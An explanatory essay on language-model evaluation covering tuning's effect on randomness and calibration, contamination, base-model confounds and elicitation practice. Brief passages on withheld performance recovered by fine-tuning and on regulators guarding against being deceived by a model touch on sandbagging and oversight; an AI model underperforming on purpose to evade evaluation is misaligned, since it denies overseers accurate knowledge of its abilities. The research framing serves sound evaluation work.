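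A test with real opinion surveys is more convincing, because the prompt did not contain the answer. Jang, Kim and Lee had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as each of 100 people described to it, then compared the totals with the real results. The average error was 0.46, but it was only 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o in one call how the public had answered. GPT-4o therefore had information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers did not reflect.

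### Why one answer takes over

Because software draws each token at random, a model that should choose A 70 percent of the time only has to give A a probability of 0.7. Pretraining encourages such probabilities. If 70 percent of similar texts continue with A and the rest with B, a model that gives A probability $p$ has an average loss of

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Training that scores whole responses works differently. If A earns reward $r_A$ and B earns $r_B$, the average reward is

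$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$$

If A earns even slightly more, the expected reward is highest at $p = 1$. Unless something else in the training limits how far the probabilities shift, the model does best by always giving the answer with the higher reward.

Without any instruction about percentages, GPT-4o's probability for A was already about 670 times its probability for B. With the instruction to choose A 70 percent of the time, A was about 2.5 million times as probable as B. A user would need a temperature of about 17 to get the requested 70/30 split, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2. Such a high temperature would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens likely.

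### Base models against their tuned versions

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Jang, Kim and Lee used open models to test whether tuning was the cause. The table shows average errors on the five tasks.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

OLMo-2's error also rose at every stage of training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Rewards cannot explain the whole increase, because the error had already risen after SFT, which uses the same loss as pretraining. SFT may raise the error because instruction datasets usually pair each request with a single response, which gives the model little practice at spreading its probability.

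More training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 and was trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code. Its error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203.

Only the base models had worked examples in their prompts. To rule out this difference as the cause, the researchers put the examples in every prompt and varied the weights:

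$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model, and $\alpha = 1.25$ makes the change from tuning a quarter larger. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.291 at 0.5, 0.459 at 1 and 0.519 at 1.25. The error rose similarly between the base and SFT versions of OLMo-2, although going from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 0.25$ made no difference.

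These experiments are good evidence that tuning concentrates a model's answers, but much weaker evidence that the base models could draw from a requested distribution. A program that ignored the instructions and chose evenly among the options would have an average error of 0.18 on the same five tasks, slightly better than all three base models. Much of the base models' lead over the tuned models may therefore come simply from spreading their answers across the options.

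The 70/30 task separates the two explanations better, because an even choice scores 0.20 on it. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen base models scored below that, at 0.15, 0.03 and 0.08, so they followed the percentages to some extent. The tuned Mistral and Qwen models both scored 0.30, the same as always answering A. But the tuned Llama model scored 0.02, better than its base model, so tuning does not always destroy this skill.

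Knowledge of the distributions seems to survive tuning. When Jang, Kim and Lee had the two Llama models write lists of 20 draws, the tuned model was more accurate than its base model on four of the five tasks. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on their knowledge of real-world distributions. The tuned model did at least as well as its base model in every pair, although all the models scored poorly.

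Tuned models mostly fail to turn this knowledge into varied answers across separate calls. A changed default probably doesn't fully explain this, since even direct instructions to correct the imbalance barely helped GPT-4o. Rewording the survey questions and reordering their options from call to call lowered its error from 0.46 to 0.36, but then the variation came from the prompts. Researchers could test whether the skill is lost or just hard to reach by training a tuned model on a few examples of correctly spread answers and then testing it on other distributions. If it needed far fewer examples than a model that never had the skill, much of the skill must have survived.

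### Newer models

Jang, Kim and Lee repeated their tests on five other tuned models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 47 in all 200 calls for a number from 1 to 100, and Gemini 3 Flash picked 42 in 91 percent. GPT-5.4 did much better. Its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11 percent of calls, and its average error on the five drawing tasks was about 0.29. With lists of 20, no model's error was above 0.05 on any task.

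*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 problems that each call for a random output, such as the number of faulty parts in an inspection. It collects 100 outputs per problem and uses a statistical test to check whether they could plausibly have come from the right distribution. No model passed the test on more than 40 percent of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed on 15.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4.7 percent. With only two outputs per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 97.8 percent, so a tester who looked at so few would rarely notice the failure.

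The failure can have practical consequences. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to guard four computer servers by inspecting one at random on each call. If a model chose each server equally often, an attacker who knew its habits would succeed 75 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server in 70 percent of calls and two of the others almost never, so such an attacker could succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

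Gu and colleagues also compared two newer open models with their base versions on picking a digit from 0 to 9. The tuned Qwen3-8B gave one digit a 66 percent probability, while its base model gave no digit more than 14 percent. The result for OLMo 3 was nearly the same. As before, a base model with no preference among the digits would also look random on this task.

Tuned models did well when given a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a draw based on it. Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more weights could convert that number into a random digit or a draw from a bell curve accurately enough to pass statistical tests. So they can do the calculation and lack only a source of randomness.

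West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models also did better than aligned models at rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, where a predictable player loses, and at original creative writing. Among the models they tested, those that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to score lower on these tasks.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

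Tuning can distort a model's probabilities on ordinary questions too. A model is well calibrated if answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known source for the finding that tuning harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it when noting that calibration can get worse even when accuracy improves.

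Researchers usually measure the problem with expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by the probability the model gave them, find the gap between each group's average probability and its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 0.9 and 70 of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.2.

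Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured this error on MMLU for six newer models. They also ran the tuned models without a chat template, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the chat format.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
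| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate after tuning, but their calibration got worse. The training caused most of this decline, and the template added a little more.

Preference training and reinforcement learning seem to harm calibration more than SFT does, as one would expect if rewards push probabilities toward 0 and 1. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than the version that also had preference training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362.

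*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tuned Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for the same family. The result evidently depends on how researchers ask the questions and measure confidence.

When instruction tuning does worsen calibration, much of the information about which answers are right seems to survive. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) rescales a tuned model's probabilities with a single temperature, chosen with the help of a small base model. This lowered GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 percent. One temperature value can supply very little of that information, so the rest must come from GPT-4o's own probabilities. *BaseCal* (2026) recovers better calibrated confidence from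 a tuned model's internal states.

A low calibration error can be misleading, however. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The same problem affects another result from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that tuned models were less confident in an answer, and better calibrated, when it appeared in the user's turn instead of the assistant's. They asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved calibration.

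A better test measures both calibration error and how often the model gives a right answer more confidence than a wrong one. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) measured both after applying further SFT to a Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning. Calibration error fell to 0.034, and a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one about 88 percent of the time. This shows that the damage is reversible, but not that the old ability was still there, because the new training covered the same seven tasks as the test and could have taught the model how confident to be on each. Testing on other tasks would help settle this.

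### The alignment tax

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning, its scores fell below GPT-3's on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability caused by training a model to behave as people want. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning made these drops much smaller.

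That remedy shows that the tax is partly avoidable, but not what happened to the abilities. Continued training on ordinary text could have kept the model from forgetting how to translate. It could also have kept the model giving the short answers that these tests require. A model that has learned to answer in full sentences may lose points on a reading test even if it understands the passage.

Researchers can easily check whether instruction tuning has hidden an ability by giving the tuned model worked examples in the expected format. If the examples restore the score, the ability was only harder to reach. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* shows this on GSM8K, where tuned models caught up with base models once they had examples. If examples do not help, researchers can retrain the model on the task and see how fast it recovers. Donoway and colleagues propose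 a measure of how much a model has to learn during fine-tuning, which would suit this test well.

### Predicting what people will do

Base models also predict human behavior better than tuned models do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. The tasks ranged from judging whether a word exists to gambling and economic games. For each response, the researchers measured the probability a model gave to what the person did.

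The base model did better than its tuned version in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging about a tenth of a standard deviation for instruction-tuned models, but they have grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap was 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same period, so worse base models do not explain the growing gap.

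Binz and colleagues describe the result as a form of alignment tax. Overconfidence explains only part of the result. If tuning had only pushed the probabilities toward 0 and 1, the tuned models would have picked the most common human response as often as before, but they picked it less often. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites what base models have learned about human shortcuts and mistakes.

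The gap could come from a new default, with the tuned model predicting the correct response where a person would often choose another. The tuned model is less likely to have simply misunderstood the task, because each transcript includes the participant's earlier responses, which serve much like worked examples. Adding the participant's age, education and other details made almost no difference, but those details did not tell the model to expect mistakes. A direct test would be to tell the tuned model to expect them and check whether the gap closes. If the gap remained, researchers could train the base and tuned models on the same small set of transcripts and see whether the tuned model catches up on experiments that neither has seen.

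## What does a passed or failed prompt show about capability?

A failed prompt shows only that one way of asking, with one set of sampling settings, did not bring out the ability. Another prompt might have. A success is stronger evidence, because the model must have had some way of reaching the answer. But it may have memorized the answer or followed a pattern that happened to lead there, and a tester has to rule out both before concluding that the model has the ability.

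Researchers sometimes conclude too much from a failed prompt. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* asked models questions such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and treated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's estimate of how common this is. It also tried a second method, likelihood prompting. The models did badly, and the paper concludes that language models "do not contain knowledge" of such distributions. Two kinds of prompt cannot establish this, because the claim covers everything in the models' weights. Jang, Kim and Lee found that GPT-4o was much more accurate on opinion surveys when asked how the public had answered than when it answered as one person at a time. A question about one 16-year-old may therefore be a poor test of a model's knowledge of 16-year-olds in general.

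### Memorized answers

A model can pass a test because of contamination, meaning that its training data contained the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* measured this effect by pretraining small models, with up to 344 million weights, on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, which the researchers attribute to memorization. Long solutions were far harder to memorize than short ones, and sampling at a high temperature weakened the effect. Memorization therefore explains a correct multiple-choice letter more easily than a correct page of working.

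People outside a company usually cannot check for contamination because they don't have the training data. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* looked at 30 models and found that developers had reported the overlap for only 9. Even with the data, a search for exact matches misses paraphrased test questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items in three ways, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Testers without the training data can instead write new questions or change the numbers in old ones.

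### A pattern that looks like logic

Even when a question is new, a model can answer it correctly by following a pattern that happens to give the right answer. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) gives an example. Suppose the prompt is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the model continues with "Sam made dinner." The conclusion is valid, so the model seems to have reasoned correctly.

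The model could have produced the same words without using logic or the meaning of "if". Earlier research found two simple mechanisms in language models that would together be enough. One picks out the name that has appeared only once, which here is Sam. The other finds where that name appeared earlier and copies the words that followed it, "made dinner".

Changing the second sentence of the prompt from "Ann had lunch" to "Sam made dinner" reveals the pattern. The same two mechanisms then produce "Ann had lunch", which does not follow, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann had not had lunch.

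Chan and colleagues combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of actions to make 7,600 prompts with a valid conclusion, then made a matching invalid version of each. They gave all the prompts to 13 base models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and always took the most probable next token. An output counted as completing the pattern only if it began with the exact sentence the pattern predicts. Most of the models completed the pattern for most prompts of both kinds.

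A few models completed it less often, notably the smallest Gemma model on the invalid prompts. When the researchers read the outputs, they mostly found other invalid or irrelevant conclusions, such as "Ann had dinner" or a sentence in the wrong tense, so these models had not detected the fallacy.

The experiment shows why a success needs a control. A tester who had used only the 7,600 valid prompts would have concluded that these models are good at elementary logic. The experiment shows less about what the models cannot do, because they were never asked whether a conclusion follows. A writer who sets out two statements and then "Therefore," nearly always goes on to state a conclusion, so a good predictor of text should do the same even if it could tell that the conclusion is invalid. To test whether the models can tell, researchers could give them examples of both "yes" and "no" answers and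 then ask whether each conclusion follows.

The experiment also measured only outputs, so it does not show that the two mechanisms produced them. People often make this mistake too, and someone who tried to reason and failed would write the same sentence. Chan and colleagues reply that calling the output a reasoning error assumes the model was aiming at a valid conclusion, which they dispute.

### Is a base model attempting the task?

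Chan and colleagues call this uncertainty the instruction-following confound. Pretraining rewards a base model for predicting the next part of a text, whether or not that part is correct, so its output may not be an attempt at the right answer. If it isn't, a wrong output is weak evidence about the model's ability.

Better pretraining data would not remove the problem, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. A base model that continues a multiple-choice question with "C" might go on to explain why C is a common mistake. Scoring software usually reads only the first letter, so it would mark the answer wrong. Chan and colleagues found such passages in OLMo 2's pretraining data, including an intentionally flawed solution to a probability problem.

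They compare base models to an image classifier trained only to tell benign tumors from malignant ones. If someone used it to guess patients' gender and it did worse on older patients, that would be no reason to expect the same bias in a classifier trained to recognize gender. Likewise, they argue, mistakes by base models do not show that instruction-tuned models will make the same ones. They recommend that researchers mainly use instruction-tuned models to study reasoning. Since these models are trained to carry out requests, their failures are better evidence that they lack an ability.

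They consider three objections:

- *Base models have often trained on instructions too.* Chan and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurred, but reply that pretraining data does not deliberately exclude faulty reasoning, whereas the data for instruction tuning does.
- *Prompts and other methods can get base models to follow instructions.* They agree, and regard these methods as ways to control for the confound. They warn that worked examples bring a problem of their own, since a model may merely copy the format of the answers or how often each answer occurs.
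- *Base models' scores are useful for tracking progress, because they often predict scores after tuning.* They don't dispute this, but point out that it leaves open how much of a later gain comes from better reasoning and how much from better instruction following.

Given the first reply, the confound is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. Liu and colleagues' counts of attempts at bare questions suggest that it can explain few of the Qwen2.5 models' failures on those questions, but more of DeepSeek-V3-Base's. Testers can also manage the problem with worked examples by changing the examples, or balancing the answers in them, and seeing whether the model's answers change.

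The argument is therefore a reason to add controls to tests of base models, not to discard the tests. Chan and colleagues' conclusion also allows for tests that control for the confound. An ability can be a by-product of training and still be real. A model that can solve a problem will predict the next line of a worked solution better than one that cannot, so training on text can reward the ability indirectly. If a base model solves new problems, and a tester has ruled out shortcuts like the one with Ann and Sam, the training objective is no reason to dismiss the result. The argument is a stronger reason to doubt what failures show about capability.

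Testing an instruction-tuned model instead only partly solves the problem. Such a model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability, such as an unfamiliar output format. And because tuning can add or hide abilities, a result for the tuned model doesn't necessarily hold for its base model.

### Reading probabilities instead of text

A tester can avoid some of these problems by looking at the model's probabilities. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared this method with asking the model a question. To test whether a model has learned that a plural subject takes a plural verb, a tester can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The tester can also quote the fragment in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. If a model's answers always matched its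 own predictions, both methods would give the same result.

Hu and Levy ran both kinds of test on word prediction, the plausibility of events (an archer is more likely to release an arrow than an interview), and grammar. Reading the probabilities directly gave the best results except in a few cases of word prediction and plausibility. The two methods agreed less as the question became less like plain word prediction. On grammar, models that scored above chance did better when the prompt contained both a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence than when it contained only one.

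They conclude that a model that fails a prompt of this kind may still have the linguistic knowledge. Five of their six models were instruction-tuned, so tuning alone does not rule this out. However, the prompts contained no worked examples, and examples might have narrowed the gap.

Direct measurement has an unfair advantage on word prediction because the probabilities are the model's prediction. The grammar results are more informative, but a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so this comparison works only for nearly identical sentences. Reading probabilities also shows only that the model contains the information, so someone who needs a model to explain a grammatical error still needs the prompted test.

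The choice of method can also distort comparisons between models. Hu and Frank found that smaller models had larger performance gaps between demanding and less demanding tests. They describe a less demanding test as purer, though not necessarily easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning a sum into a story also tests reading, which may hide a model's ability to calculate.

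In one of their tests, 13 base models had to continue a pattern of digits. The researchers scored the models in two ways, by letting them write the continuation and by comparing the probabilities they gave to a fixed set of options. The gap between the two scores was smaller for larger models, but guessing could explain part of this, because a model without the ability sometimes picks the right option by chance but almost never writes the right digits by chance.

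The way they measured the gap makes the problem worse. They used log odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model guesses among four options and gets 25 percent right, but writes the correct answer 1 percent of the time. Its gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 3.5$$

A strong model that gets 90 percent right when choosing answers and 80 percent right when writing them has a gap of only 0.8. The weak model's gap is more than four times as large, even though it has no hidden ability.

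Their grammar test avoids this problem, because guessing gives 50 percent with either method. The gap also shrank with model size on this test, but the result only just reached statistical significance, and the gap stayed fairly flat in two of the model families. The evidence from word prediction was much clearer. Hu and Frank also followed one OLMo model through pretraining and found that its abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding tests.

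A model can seem to gain an ability much earlier or later in pretraining depending on the form of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) examined how a model recalled facts at different points in pretraining, and found that it became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Negated multiple-choice questions took 868,000 steps, and checking whether a statement was true took even longer.

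In this case, the ability to produce an answer came before the ability to choose one, the reverse of what Hu and Frank found with digits. A likely reason is that Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, whereas an ordinary multiple-choice question also requires the model to match the answer to a letter.

### Giving every model the same practice

Multiple-choice format also affects which models seem better. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They separated models trained before November 2023 from later ones because developers began around then to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining, which the paper calls "training on the test task". Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the model to have seen any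 test questions. A model that has answered thousands of multiple-choice questions will be better at answering new ones.

They modeled each score as

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, and $r$ is the accuracy from guessing. Accuracy stays at $r$ until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$ and then rises at a rate set by $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at the same pretraining compute. $\theta$ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Every prompt contained five worked examples, so examples alone were not enough to remove this advantage.

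The researchers then trained all the models on the same examples for each benchmark before testing them again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly, some from chance-level scores to well above chance, while newer ones gained little. The newer models' remaining advantage was small and statistically insignificant.

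They tested their explanation in two more ways. First, they gave the practice to only some copies of the older models. Those copies gained an advantage much like that of the newer models, and giving all the copies more practice removed it. Second, they used two tests on which newer models had no advantage, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations), which are normally scored by comparing the probabilities of complete answers. When the researchers rewrote these tests in the multiple-choice format of MMLU, the newer models did better than the older ones. When they instead scored MMLU by the probabilities of complete answers, the newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared.

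For MMLU, this is strong evidence that the newer models were mainly better at multiple-choice questions and did not know more than older models that had used the same compute. GSM8K is harder to interpret, because there was no similar change of format to separate skill from familiarity. The models went through about 200 million tokens of practice data three times, which was more than twice the training that turned Google's base model into FLAN. That may well have taught the older models mathematics. If so, the newer models' lead before the practice could have been a real difference in skill.

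Equal practice also changed the order of the models. On GSM8K, the average model moved 7.7 places and one moved 21. Before the practice, every model in the Pythia family scored no better than guessing, as if making them larger had achieved nothing. Afterward, the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families all improved with compute at much the same rate. By one measure, the progress since November 2023 in what models achieve for a given amount of compute shrank to a sixth of its apparent size. (Newer models often use more compute, so this does not mean that the best models had hardly improved.)

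Practice also made jumps in ability less sudden. Without it, the older models scored near chance on MMLU until about $10^{22}$ operations of pretraining. After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to improve at $6 \times 10^{20}$, about 17 times less compute. Compute alone then explained 95 percent of the variation in scores, up from 63 percent. The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave credit for the probability placed on the right answer, although some researchers had suggested that such jumps arise from scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. It became smoother when they stopped requiring the multiple-choice format. Much of the jump probably reflected a new ability to take the test rather than new knowledge.

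However, the choice of practice material can create new differences. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 percent depending on the dataset.

They propose practice that needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question teaches the model the format. The model then attempts the test questions many times, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. If 9 of 16 attempts at a problem give the answer 27, the training rewards 27, whether or not it is correct. Almost all the information about the answers therefore comes from the model.

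Before this practice, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B tuned for reasoning scored 27 points higher on average than their base model. Afterward, the gap almost vanished. Versions trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, which suggests that learning from a stronger model added something that practice alone could not bring out. Scores were nearly as high on half of the test questions that the practice had not used, so the models had not just settled on answers to particular questions, though they could still have become better at mathematics in general.

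The prompt may also have caused part of the original gap. Wang and Heckel took the base model's first score from Liu and colleagues, whose results for this model depended heavily on the prompt.

### Following up a failed test

In a hypothetical test of whether a base model can work out days of the week, a tester gives it 200 questions such as "Today is Tuesday. What day will it be in 17 days?" Each day of the week is the correct answer equally often. The model gets three right, and most of its outputs are further questions about dates. So far, the tester has learned almost nothing about the model's ability, because the model rarely attempted the task.

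The tester adds eight solved questions to the prompt as examples. If the model now gets 170 of the 200 right, the lack of examples caused the earlier failure, and the tester can credit the model with the ability after checking that its answers change correctly with the numbers. If every output is now a weekday but only 30 are right, the examples have removed the confound by getting the model to answer the question, but there is still no sign of the ability, because guessing would get about 29 right. The tester should also try examples that show the steps, because some models can solve a problem only if they write out the intermediate results.

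**Answer probabilities.** Next, the tester compares the probabilities of the seven weekdays after "The answer is". Guessing would rarely put the right day first on more than 40 questions. If the model does so on 58, it has some relevant information that doesn't appear in its written answers. The tester then checks which questions these are. If they all ask about tomorrow or the day after, the model may have learned the order of the days but be unable to count 17 days ahead. If it ranks the right day first on only 29 questions, the result is still inconclusive, because this check does not let it work through the steps.

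**Light fine-tuning.** The tester trains the model on 100 solved questions that do not appear in the test, and the model's score rises to 88 percent. The training may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. Although 100 examples is a small number, it could be enough to teach the rule, which is only to divide by seven and count forward by the remainder. If the score had stayed at the level of guessing, that would be evidence that the model lacks the ability, though the training method could also be at fault. The tester could strengthen this evidence by showing that the same method works on a model known to have the ability.

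To check whether fine-tuning taught the model the ability, the tester can repeat the fine-tuning on a weaker model. The best choice is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, since it has the same architecture and token vocabulary. The tester trains it on the same 100 questions with the same settings. If the checkpoint also reaches 88 percent, the fine-tuning can produce this score from a worse starting point, so the first model's success is no longer good evidence that it had the ability before fine-tuning. This result doesn't show that the first model lacked the ability, because both models may have had it.

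If the weaker model learns to answer with a weekday but still guesses which one, the later pretraining must have helped the stronger model, perhaps by giving it the ability itself or knowledge that made the rule easy to learn. The tester can narrow this down by measuring how quickly the stronger model improves, as Donoway and colleagues propose.

The control works only if the training is light. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) finetuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models on CoLA, a grammar test. With the full training set, even the weakest checkpoint scored above chance, so comparing them with that much data could not have separated weak models from strong ones. With less data, only stronger checkpoints scored above chance. A tester should therefore try several amounts of training and look for a range in which the two models differ.

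Fine-tuning can also recover performance that a model was trained to withhold. If every check fails, the tester can report that these methods, with this much effort, did not bring out the ability. That result is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than the original three correct answers were, though a better method could still bring it out.

### What evaluators and rules require

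When testing for dangerous capabilities, evaluators and regulators now treat weak elicitation as a source of error that testers have to reduce. To avoid mistaking a failure to follow instructions for a missing ability, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asks testers to perform "at least basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, and general agency" before they test a model (METR, 2024). It also asks them to let the model reason in writing and use a command line. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses, since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

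*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) for its own researchers, calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against test data leaking into training. Researchers should try different prompts, give the model appropriate tools, fix obvious failures and report both the methods that worked and those that didn't. The institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

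AISI also increasingly supplements its pass rates by analyzing records of what a model did during a test. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would get the model to solve more tasks. The records can also reveal a software bug that made a task impossible and would otherwise look like a failure by the model.

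In the European Union, the main text is the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the law's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026.

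According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to minimize the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. Their elicitation must match what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time per answer.

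The code also covers access for outside testers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), adequate access can include the model's internal states, its scores for each token and the version with the fewest safety measures. Without the token scores, an outside tester cannot compare answer probabilities. Hu and Levy saw such access end in 2023, when OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens for one of its models.

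The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compares the practice of eight companies with these requirements. It records that Anthropic varied how much computing Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use in cybersecurity tests and reported results over five attempts in some tests related to weapons. METR (2025) has also published an example company safety framework based on the code. The framework requires state-of-the-art elicitation and adds safety margins, which make sense because even a careful search may miss the best elicitation method.

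Newer guidance increasingly has to cover agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. According to a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tests of agents also depend on the agent's reliability and the software around the model. The document refers testers to more specialized guides, including one from the US standards agency NIST.

These requirements serve a different purpose from the weekday example. A scientist asking what pretraining taught a model needs the weaker model as a control, to tell whether fine-tuning brought out an ability or added it. A regulator asking whether someone could misuse the model may not need that distinction. If 100 examples are enough to make a model dangerous, and a misuser could obtain them and train the model, the risk is the same whether the training brought out the ability or added it.

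## What does a prompted test show about how a model tends to behave?

A model's propensity is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation, as distinct from what it can do. OpenAI's Codex, for example, could write good code but tended to write buggy code when the prompt contained bugs. One suitable prompt can be enough to reveal a capability. A propensity is an average over the situations in which people use the model:

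$$\text{propensity} = \sum_s w(s)\,P(\text{behavior} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is a situation of the kind in question and $w(s)$ is its share of all such situations. Suppose that 80 percent of users who state a wrong opinion do so tentatively and 20 percent insist on it. If a model agrees with 10 percent of the tentative users and 60 percent of the insistent ones, its propensity to agree is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20 percent. A tester who wrote only insistent prompts would report 60 percent.

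Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, show that a model can have a capability it seldom uses. They fixed the first two tokens of every response from the Olmo-3-7B base model so that the response began a new paragraph with "Okay". The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model could already solve most of these problems but seldom began in a way that led to a solution. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. They found no effective opening for another base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

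### Whose words does a base model predict?

When a base model writes "I want" or "I refuse", it is predicting what some writer or character would say. In its training text, "I" meant whoever was writing or speaking, such as a blogger, a senator, or a detective in a novel. The model's prediction sums over possible speakers, just as it sums over kinds of document. If half of the likely speakers would refuse a request, a good predictor refuses about half the time, even if none of those speakers is undecided.

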